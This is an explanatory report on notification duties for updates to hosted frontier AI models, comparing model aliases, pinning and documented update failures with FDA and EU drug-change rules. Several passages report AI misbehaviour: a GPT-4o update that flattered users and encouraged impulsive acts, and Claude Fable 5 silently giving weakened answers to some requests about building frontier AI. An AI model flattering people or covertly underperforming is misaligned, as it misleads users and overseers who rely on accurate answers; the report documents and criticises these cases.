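# Tiered notification duties for updates to frontier AI models

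## How a hosted model changes while its name stays the same

Many companies and public bodies build products on AI models that other companies run. A hospital's tool for drafting letters, or a bank's customer assistant, sends text to a model on another company's servers and shows the user the response. The company running the model can change it at any time. A hospital might spend two months testing its tool and approve it, only for the model to start refusing different requests or formatting its output in a way that the hospital's software cannot read. The hospital may learn of the change from an email, a public log or complaints, or it may never learn of it.

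A proposed tiered notification duty would require the company that runs a model to sort its changes by risk and warn customers before the riskier ones take effect. Drug manufacturers must already sort and report changes to approved medicines in a similar way. Whether AI companies should owe such a duty depends partly on which parts of a hosted model can change and how many of those parts customers can already keep fixed.

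### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

A *provider*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Chinese company DeepSeek, develops a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and serves it to others. A *deployer* is a business or public body that builds a product or service on a provider's model. The European Union's AI Act calls many of these "downstream providers". The deployer's software usually reaches the model through an *API* (application programming interface). It sends a request containing some text, a few settings and the name of a model, and the provider's servers return an answer. That name is often the deployer's only indication of which model it is using.

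Some model names identify a *snapshot*, a fixed version of the model that the name should always return. Other names are *aliases*, which the provider can point to a new snapshot without the deployer changing anything. Calling a named snapshot instead of an alias is known as *pinning*. According to OpenAI's developer reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots let a customer "lock in a specific version of the model". Pinning works only until the provider retires the snapshot, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises advance notice of retirements.

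It can be hard to tell from a model's name whether it is a snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot and will always refer to the same model. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that names like the second can be pointed to a different model. OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot", although it pointed that name to newer models in June, August and October 2026, and it recommends other models for products in live use. Google replaces the model behind each of its "latest" names with every new release, after two weeks' notice by e-mail. For most live products, it advises using "stable" models instead, which it says "usually don't change".

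### Ten models under one name

The alias deepseek-chat is a well-documented example of a name that stayed the same while the model behind it changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten releases under that alias in nineteen months. The dates and details below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

| Date | Version behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
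| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Better instruction-following; valid JSON output up from 78% to 85% |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role-play |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | Merger of the chat and coding models |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Score on a mathematics test up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | A new model, with the API unchanged |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning; a different writing style |
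| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | One model for both quick and "thinking" answers |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English; better agents |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Upgrade to V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Upgrade to V3.2 |

A deployer that called deepseek-chat throughout would have run ten different models without having to change its code. Some stayed for months, while V3.1-Terminus lasted a week. Nearly all the changes that DeepSeek described were improvements on average, but it is hard to predict from an average how a change will affect one product. A company that had tuned its instructions to the old writing style, or built its software around the old model's habits with JSON (a text format that programs can read), would still have had to recheck its work.

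DeepSeek published each of these changes with a version and a date, but it seems not to have given developers time to prepare, at least in August 2025. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025), an e-mail to developers dated the day after the V3.1 entry in the log, announced the switch as already made. The alias moved once more, to V4-Flash in April 2026, and DeepSeek gave three months' warning that it would remove the name itself. Requests to the alias stopped working on 24 July, according to *DeepSeek Chat (legacy alias)* (2026), a third-party reference page.

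In September 2026, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, so even the version number in the name no longer matched the model that answered. In October, it began serving another version under the newer name deepseek-flash.

### The parts of a hosted service

The changes described so far were to the model itself, and pinning would have solved the problem wherever the provider offered it. But a deployer buys answers from a service with many parts, and most of these can change while the model stays the same.

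The **weights** are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. New training can alter almost any behaviour. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek replaced the V4-Flash preview with a version of the same architecture and size. DeepSeek had repeated only the later stages of training, but the new version scored well above the larger V4-Pro preview on tests of agent work. Pinning a version does keep the weights fixed. Anthropic, for instance, promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model identifier.

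**Numerical precision** is roughly the number of digits the servers use to store and multiply those weights. Lower precision saves money and can change answers. A fixed name is a weaker guarantee here. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI served the openly available model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while its competitor Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. OpenAI warns in its *Advanced usage* guide that outputs may differ because of configuration changes on its side. It offers developers a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings changes. OpenAI says it may update the numerical configuration a few times a year. The fingerprint can alert a deployer to a change but doesn't show what the change does.

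Software has to encode an image as numbers before a model can use it, and OpenAI fixed bugs in that step twice in 2026 without renaming the models. In March, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4 and told customers they did not need to do anything. In September it fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. Pinning either GPT-6 name would not have kept the old behaviour.

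The **system prompt** is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text, so rewording it can alter tone, length or even competence. Deployers that call a model directly generally write their own. Those that build on a provider's ready-made agent may inherit the provider's prompt, which can change even when the model is pinned. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to the company's coding product in April 2026, that told the model to write less. One later test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. Anthropic's API was unaffected.

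**Safety classifiers** are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Making one stricter can cause refusals where the model used to answer, and making it looser can let through content that a deployer may have relied on the provider to block. Pinning a model version does not prevent these changes. Anthropic lists classifiers, along with the request router and the logic that picks each next word, among the infrastructure that can change while the weights stay fixed. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, but they may matter more to a deployer whose users are newly blocked. Anthropic explains elsewhere that a refusal from one of these classifiers arrives as a normal response, not an error, so software that checks only for errors will miss it.

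**Routing** decides which model handles a request. A change in the routing rules can send some of a deployer's traffic to a stronger or weaker model. Pinning may not prevent this, because it fixes the model the deployer requests, which may differ from the one that responds. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes monitors that sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

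**Retrieval** means fetching documents for the model to read before it answers. When the provider runs the search, a new index or ranking method can give the same model different documents, which may change its answer. **Tools** are programs that the model can operate, such as a browser or a code runner, and a revised tool can return different results or fail in new ways. Pinning the model prevents neither kind of change. The software around the tools can also change. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI changed a default in its service for building agents, so that the step that condenses a long conversation now runs in the background. OpenAI warned that this could use more tokens, the units of text it bills by, but customers could restore the old behaviour with a setting.

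The last part is the **computing budget per answer**, which sets how long a model reasons before it replies. A smaller budget makes answers faster and cheaper, but often worse on hard tasks. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in its coding product from high to medium, then restored it a month later after users complained. Pinning the model name does not protect a deployer from a new default. Stating the level in every request is safer, provided the provider does not change how much computing "medium" allows.

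Pinning a model reliably keeps its weights fixed and may keep its numerical precision fixed. A notification duty limited to new weights would miss most of the changes that can happen under a pinned name. But requiring notice of every adjustment would overwhelm deployers with notices about changes like the one in February 2026, when OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and reported that the weights were unchanged.

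### When an update is silent

A *silent update* is a change that affects a model's behaviour and is not publicly tied to a named version and date. The term comes from Abraham and Bucknall, who define it in two ways. In their main text, the change must "materially" affect what users experience, and any public disclosure means it is no longer silent. The definition they use for scoring providers drops "materially" and requires the disclosure to give a named version and an effective date. The second definition is more useful because it can be applied without first arguing about what is material.

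The deepseek-chat upgrades pass it easily, so they were not silent. OpenAI's September image fix is a harder case. The company published the date and the names of the affected models, but "GPT-6 Sol" referred to the faulty service before 25 September and to the repaired one afterwards. A deployer that recorded only that it tested GPT-6 Sol cannot tell from its records whether it tested the faulty service or the repaired one.

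Restrictions on a model can also be hard for users to notice when there has been no update. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. After protests, Anthropic promised to make the restriction visible. Silicon Canals reported that flagged requests would go to an older model with a notice in the chat interface, and that API customers would receive an explicit reason for the refusal. This safeguard was in place from launch, so it was not an update, but a provider could add a similar one to an existing service with as little notice.

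### The duty in outline

A provider can disclose a change without giving deployers advance warning, as happened with the e-mail about V3.1, so the duty discussed here goes further than disclosure. Before changing a hosted model, the provider would assign the change a *tier*, a risk class that determines who is told, how early, and whether anyone must agree first. It would then announce the change to deployers on the timetable for that tier. Someone outside the company would need a way to verify that the provider had declared the change and had not picked too low a tier. Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, though they do not claim that AI carries the same risks.

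The drug comparison probably fits worst when it comes to classifying updates. Anthropic's instruction to write less was a tiny edit, and several weeks of internal testing found no problem with it. Neither the size of the change nor the provider's first round of tests would have put it in a high tier. Verification is also difficult, because a deployer normally sees only the answers and a model name supplied by the provider.

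Urgent fixes need an exception. A *safety patch* is a change made mainly to stop a harmful behaviour or close a route to misuse, and announcing one two weeks ahead could give people exploiting the flaw two more weeks to use it. The provider would ship such a patch at once and explain it afterwards. It is hard to decide how wide the exception should be, because a provider could describe many changes as safety measures. Anthropic could have described the hidden restriction in Fable 5 that way, and much of the protest was about the restriction being hidden.

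## What model updates have done to the products built on them

Warning deployers takes time and reduces providers' flexibility, so the case for requiring it depends on how much damage updates do. The evidence comes from outside researchers' tests of models before and after an update, providers' published accounts of their own mistakes, and one survey of companies about changing models. None of it includes a count of the products an update broke, so any estimate of the size of the problem rests on a fairly small set of cases.

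### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's two most widely used models. The researchers put the same questions to both snapshots through the API, with a setting that kept random variation low. The results below come from the paper's revised version.

| Task | What they measured | March | June |
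|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in an interval (500 intervals) | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506) | Direct answers | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
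| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |

(A number is happy if replacing it again and again with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For 13, the steps are 1 + 9 = 10 and then 1 + 0 = 1.)

Some scores rose sharply and others fell sharply, and OpenAI presumably intended some of the changes. In June, GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions and was much better at resisting a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's rules). The older GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4. For example, its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

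GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some of the old version's mistakes and made new ones on questions the old version had answered correctly. These new mistakes, known as negative flips, can hurt a product even when the average score holds steady.

Models also vary from run to run, so some disagreement between versions is due to chance. To measure this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. Answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% changed between March and June, which is well beyond chance. They reported this check for only one model and one task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticizes all published studies of this kind, including Chen and colleagues',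 for not stating how small a change their methods could detect.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour?

Some headline writers took the first version of the paper to mean ChatGPT was getting stupider. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the paper had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Capability, meaning what a model can do, comes from months of expensive training that companies don't repeat. Behaviour, meaning what a model does in response to a particular prompt, depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper kind of training that companies redo regularly.

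Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence concerned the prime numbers. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead, they found that the March version of the model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The apparent collapse in mathematical skill was mostly a switch from one habitual guess to the other.

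Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version still scored 84%. The results probably differ because the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, which left only hard cases. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could often identify an easy composite, such as 16,450, from its last digit. The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so its score of 51.1% is about what it would have got by giving the same answer every time.

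The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of the drop came from the new version not following an instruction that the old one had followed. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's reading.

The programming result changes even more when formatting is taken into account. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code so that it would display neatly in a chat window, but a computer can't run a file containing those marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had improved at programming, but a product that ran its code directly would have failed far more often.

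A change of format can break a product even if the model has lost no ability. A person reading an answer ignores stray marks, but a deployer's software usually looks for an exact pattern, such as a word in square brackets, and passes whatever it finds to the next program. If the pattern is missing, the next program receives nothing or the wrong thing. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 followed an instruction to answer within square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version supplied the brackets but kept capitalising the first letter of the answer.

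The Wikipedia questions show the same fragility, though here the update helped. Chen and colleagues ran them through LangChain, a popular framework for building products on language models, which required answers in a particular format. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but formatted it incorrectly, and LangChain returned an error. Some of the jump from 1.2% to 37.8% may therefore come from better formatting.

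Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that developers would find little comfort in the model keeping an ability if they needed new prompts to use it. Deployers could pin the March snapshot, but at the time OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, so pinning did little more than give them time to adapt.

### Later changes under one name

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots whose dates showed that they were different versions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal under a single API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. They had a second model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science over 20 turns. GPT-5 graded the replies for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, and harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true. They compared their October 2025 results with August results from an existing benchmark,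 SpiralBench, which used the same 14 opening prompts.

In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse. GPT-4o behaved much the same in both months, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test probably doesn't explain the change. The sample was only fourteen conversations, and OpenAI can change the version behind this model name at any time. The change was also an improvement. But a deployer that had tested the model in August and written instructions to counteract its behaviour would have been relying on badly outdated results by October.

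More recent evidence comes from consumer chat services, which give users less control over versions than an API does. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same political questions twice a day. Four of the five shifted noticeably at some point during the month:

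- Mistral's chatbot began writing comments about three times as long and became less confident, on the day the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface. Mistral had announced that it would move accounts in phases from 14 September, and this one moved on the 27th.
- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments on six days. On exactly those days it also reported a different cutoff date for its knowledge, which suggests that Anthropic was serving another model or configuration under the same name.
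- Claude Opus 5, at both of the effort settings tested, gave unusually neutral answers on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. Vasilyev could not find a cause.

These changes were modest, and the chatbots still mostly agreed with one another about which policies were good or bad. But a deployer that uses a model to score things might care a great deal about a week in which far more of the scores were zero.

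### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to OpenAI giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that late in training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with changes to memory and newer data, weakened the main signal that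 had kept flattery in check, although each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version, including tests of its behaviour, "generally looked good", and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on people trying to misuse the model.

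Experienced staff at OpenAI spend time talking to each new model. Some of them felt that this one was slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the rollback.

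OpenAI didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". Under a tiered duty, a provider that misjudges an update this badly will also put it in too low a tier. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, to list their known limitations, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new version early. Both accounts concern ChatGPT, not the API, so they document harm to OpenAI's own users rather than to other companies' products.

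### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

The best-measured fault was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's system initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

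The fault affected users unevenly. On Amazon's cloud service it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it reached less than 0.0004%. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the following ones were likely to go there too. The average share of requests affected therefore understates how bad the service was for those users.

The other two faults affected how the model picks each next word. On 25 August Anthropic introduced a wrong setting that occasionally made very unlikely words look likely. Some users who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, or code with obvious errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

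Around the same time, engineers rewrote the code that chooses among likely words, partly to fix an older problem with numerical precision. They removed a temporary workaround from December 2024, which they believed was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the software that prepares code for Google's chips, which could make the system drop the most likely word. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not say what share of requests either of these two faults affected.

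Some customers complained of a decline in Claude's output in early August, but their reports looked like the usual mix of good and bad feedback. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic announced on its status page on 12 September that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). It published the full explanation by 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

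### Cases from 2026

Anthropic documented another set of problems in April 2026, in Claude Code and in the Agent SDK, a toolkit that deployers use to build their own agents. The causes were the lower default reasoning effort, the instruction to write less, and a bug in a change made on 26 March to save users money. When a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, the software was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it cleared it at every turn for the rest of the conversation. Claude therefore kept losing its record of why it had chosen to do things. Users saw repetition and odd choices of tools, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up their allowances faster.

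The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and a fix went out on 10 April. In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the complaint that it had not been open, saying it had documented the causes in full. It had, but only afterwards, except for the lower effort setting, which it explained in a message inside the product when it made the change. Most users kept the new default.

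OpenAI's cases in 2026 include the image-processing fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it fixed in September, and its models' growing habit, starting with GPT-5.1, of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explained that the habit developed gradually over several versions, without the sudden drop in a test score that usually exposes a fault. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that users had noticed it too. In a bank's customer assistant, such mentions would be embarrassing but not much worse. Still, the case shows that a provider can release several versions before it understands a change that its customers can easily see.

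Deployers sometimes learn only that something is wrong with a model. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of its API. Deployers could not tell from the first notice what the cause was, or whether answers had become worse or merely slower.

### What it costs to change models

Providers' accounts explain what went wrong on their side but include almost nothing about the work a change creates for deployers. The best available figures on that work come from an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system during the previous year while keeping the application around it (Marshall 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*).

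Of the respondents whose companies had swapped models, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort. The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55%. The other 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the original model. Of all survey respondents, about a third reported weeks of extra work, and about a fifth reported reworking the application or going back to the original model.

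Companies run into this trouble because they fit their software closely to one model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that a newer model often doesn't give better results in an application built around an older one. PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning of its own, partly because it had to repeat the work with every new model.

These figures don't directly measure the cost of an update. They are respondents' own estimates, and VentureBeat did not ask why companies had changed models or which parts they had to rework. Some companies may have moved to a different provider's model, which is likely to be a bigger change than most updates released under the same model name. Others may have had to switch because a provider was retiring the old model.

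More importantly, the companies made these swaps themselves. They knew the date, could test the new model first, and in some cases could go back. A deployer facing an unannounced update has none of these advantages. A typical update probably takes less work to adapt to than the swaps in the survey, but the deployer may have to do that work after its customers have found the problem.

### Which harms notice could have prevented

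Notice would have helped most where a provider had planned a change and knew roughly what it would do. Before Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its tests had shown that the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much faster answers. A deployer who had been warned could have chosen the higher setting in advance and avoided the worse results. A company that ran GPT-4's code directly could have made its software strip out the formatting marks if it had been able to try the June version before switching.

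The flattering version of GPT-4o and Anthropic's instruction to write less are harder cases. Both companies knew they were making a change, but their tests gave them no clear reason to stop, so a notice based on those tests would have wrongly reassured deployers. To prevent harm, the companies would have had to give deployers early access to the new version as well as the date of the change, so that deployers could test it on their own work. Early access might still not have revealed the problem with the shorter answers, since a 3% drop is hard to tell from chance in a small set of tests. The flattery was easier to spot, and some of OpenAI's staff sensed a problem just by talking to the model.

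Anthropic could not have given advance notice of the 2025 routing error or the 2026 bug that erased Claude's reasoning, because it did not know about them. A duty to announce changes cannot protect deployers from accidents like these, which account for a good part of the documented harm.

Deliberate changes did contribute to these accidents, though. Anthropic rebalanced its traffic on 29 August 2025, and it also rewrote the code that picks words. It later admitted that it had no clear way to connect the complaints it was seeing to each of its recent changes. A dated public list of those changes might have helped a deployer that suddenly found Thai in its English answers to locate the problem, although it would not have warned anyone beforehand.

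Anthropic could also have announced the repair, which replaced a fast, approximate way of finding the most likely words with an exact one. The company knew this could slightly alter which words the model considered. It told customers in the last footnote of the postmortem that a few of them might need to adjust a setting.

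## How drug law sorts changes after approval and who must be told

Anthropic could decide for itself whether and where to tell customers about that repair. By contrast, a company that sells an approved medicine in the United States must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of each change to the conditions of the approval, even a new code printed on a tablet. The risk of the change determines how early the company must notify the FDA and whether it must wait for permission.

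Section 314.70 in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers changes to approved drug applications, and its current text is in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*. An NDA is a new drug application, the file on which FDA bases its approval, and a *supplement* is a later filing that covers a change. Wechsler explained in *Regulatory Beat* (2007) that most manufacturing changes needed FDA's approval until the 1990s. In 1997 Congress wrote into law a system that sorts changes by risk.

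These filings go to the regulator, not to the hospitals and pharmacies that buy the drug. A separate, less familiar rule requires suppliers to warn the drug companies that rely on them about changes, which is closer to what a deployer of an AI model would want.

### The four tracks

A change's track depends on its potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, where these affect safety or effectiveness. The potential can be substantial, moderate or minimal, and moderate changes have two tracks. FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004) lists examples for each track (an ANDA is the shorter application for a generic drug). The examples in the table all involve moving work to a different site.

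| Track | Potential for harm | When the company may sell the changed drug | Work that moves to a different site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-approval supplement | Substantial | After FDA approves the change | Making the drug, if FDA has never inspected the new site for that kind of work |
| Changes-being-effected supplement, 30 days | Moderate | 30 days after FDA receives the filing, unless FDA objects | Making most kinds of drug, if the new site has passed inspection |
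| Changes-being-effected supplement, immediate | Moderate, in a category FDA has singled out | As soon as FDA receives the filing | Making the last intermediate chemical before the active ingredient |
| Annual report | Minimal | At once, with a report to FDA later | Labelling |

A prior-approval supplement has to describe the change and include the studies the company ran to assess it, with their data. Changing how a sterile drug is sterilised requires one. According to FDA, some changes to a manufacturing process carry a substantial risk regardless of the results of direct tests on the drug. A company can ask for a faster review if the public needs the drug urgently, or if delay would cause the company extraordinary hardship, for example after a fire.

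The 30-day track requires the same kinds of information, plus the date of the change. A company must use this track to pass a drug through two sterilising filters instead of one, even though the change sounds like an improvement.

Changes that can take effect on filing include adding a new test to the drug's quality checks and adding or strengthening a warning on the label. The warning provision has led to several court cases.

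A company doesn't have to tell FDA about a minor change beforehand, but it must assess the change's effects before selling the drug. Its annual report must give the date of each change, a full description and the data from any tests.

The direction of a change can matter as much as its size. A company usually needs prior approval to loosen one of the limits a drug must meet, but if it tightens the same limit, it reports the change in its annual report.

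### Who chooses the track

The company classifies its own change. It first checks that the changed drug still meets its *specification*, a written list of tests with a limit for each result, such as 98.0% to 102.0% on a chemical analysis. It then usually compares the drug made before and after the change. The two don't have to be identical. Often the company sets an acceptable range of difference in advance, then checks whether a confidence interval for the measured difference (a range that allows for chance variation) fits inside it.

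The track depends mainly on the kind of change, and good test results alone don't move a change to a lighter track. But if the assessment shows that the change has harmed any of the five properties, FDA recommends prior approval, even if its lists place the change on a lighter track. In one of FDA's examples, a process change that would normally take the 30-day track makes the drug break down into a new substance. FDA recommends prior approval for that change even if the company's own procedures show no safety concern.

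A list based on kinds of change would have been useful for the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering, because it could have put any new reward signal in a higher tier. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, so a system based on test results would probably have put it in a low one.

FDA can disagree with the company's choice at several points. Within the 30 days, it can reply that the change needs prior approval, and the company then may not sell the changed drug until it has that approval. It can also reply that information is missing, which stops distribution until the company supplies it. If FDA doesn't reply, the company may go ahead without approval while FDA continues to review the supplement. If FDA then disapproves the supplement, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug made with the change. It can do the same for changes that took effect on filing.

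FDA checks minor changes much later. It asks companies to describe each change in the annual report in enough detail for staff to see quickly whether it was in the right category. A company that wrongly treats a change as minor might therefore sell the altered drug for months before anyone at FDA reads about it. FDA inspectors can examine the manufacturer's records in the meantime, so the agency does not rely entirely on what companies choose to file.

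### Agreeing on the tests in advance

A company that expects to make the same kind of change more than once can propose a *comparability protocol*, a plan that names the types of change, the tests the company will run and the results that would show no harm. If the plan was not part of the original application, FDA must approve it as it would a major change. Once FDA approves the plan, the company may be able to report later changes under it in a less strict reporting category, because the agreed tests reduce the risk.

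FDA offers makers of medical software a similar option, called a predetermined change control plan. The plan lets a maker adapt its software after approval without applying again, according to *Safe before sale* (2023), the British Ada Lovelace Institute's study of what AI regulators could learn from FDA. A new use still needs a new approval.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry associations, took this approach further in its 2019 Q12 guideline. Under Q12, a company and a regulator agree on a drug's *established conditions*, the parts of the application needed to assure the drug's quality. The company must report changes to these conditions, but it can change the application's supporting information without reporting it, as long as it manages the change under its own quality system. The company proposes the conditions and a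 reporting category for each, and must justify both.

Q12 also provides for agreed change plans, known as post-approval change management protocols. The regulator first approves the plan, including the tests and the results the company must achieve. The company then makes the change, checks the results against the plan and reports the change in the agreed category, which is usually lighter than the normal one. If the results fall short, the company can't use the lighter category. FDA has published final guidance on these ICH principles, which European Pharmaceutical Review's *New harmonised guidance for post-approval changes released by FDA* describes as more predictable and efficient.

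A provider and a regulator could in principle draw up a list of established conditions for a hosted model, which might include the weights, the system prompt and the safety classifiers but leave out routine work on servers. But one of Anthropic's worst faults in 2025 grew after a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers. Drug companies can justify leaving items off their lists because they know a good deal about which manufacturing steps affect the product. Providers may not yet know enough about their own services to do the same.

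### The European Union's three types

EU law calls changes to an authorised medicine *variations* and sorts them into three main types:

- **Type IA** variations have minimal or no effect on quality, safety or efficacy. The company makes the change first and reports it afterwards, normally in a yearly update. Regulators need to hear about some of them immediately.
- **Type IB** is the default for a change that fits neither of the other types. The company notifies the regulator and waits. If the regulator raises no objection within 30 days of accepting the notification as valid, the company may proceed.
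- **Type II** variations may have a significant effect on quality, safety or efficacy. The company needs approval first, and the standard assessment takes 60 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions.

Amendments to these EU rules took effect in January 2025 and made the yearly update the normal way to report Type IA changes. New European Commission guidelines on which changes belong to which type have applied since January 2026.

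EU Type II corresponds roughly to US prior approval, Type IB to the 30-day track and Type IA to the annual report. The EU has no general counterpart to the US track that lets companies make moderate changes as soon as they file, although it has a separate procedure for urgent safety restrictions.

The two systems also treat unlisted changes differently. The EU normally classifies them as Type IB. In the United States, an unlisted change to a manufacturing process generally goes into the 30-day track, while a change to the formula or specification needs prior approval unless a rule or guidance document exempts it. The default would matter a great deal for AI models, because providers keep adding parts to their services that no list would have covered.

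### The burden of filing

Drug companies filed more than 2,600 supplements for new drugs and biologics (medicines, such as vaccines, made from living things) in 2006, according to Wechsler. Nearly 900 of them, about a third, needed prior approval. FDA's target was to review 90% of those within four months and 90% of the others within six. Today's total may be quite different.

The other two-thirds of the supplements were for moderate changes, which caused the most trouble. Companies struggled to work out which kind of filing a change needed. Phrases such as "moderate potential" helped little, because almost any change has some potential to affect a product. Some manufacturers wanted to cover moderate changes in annual reports instead of supplements.

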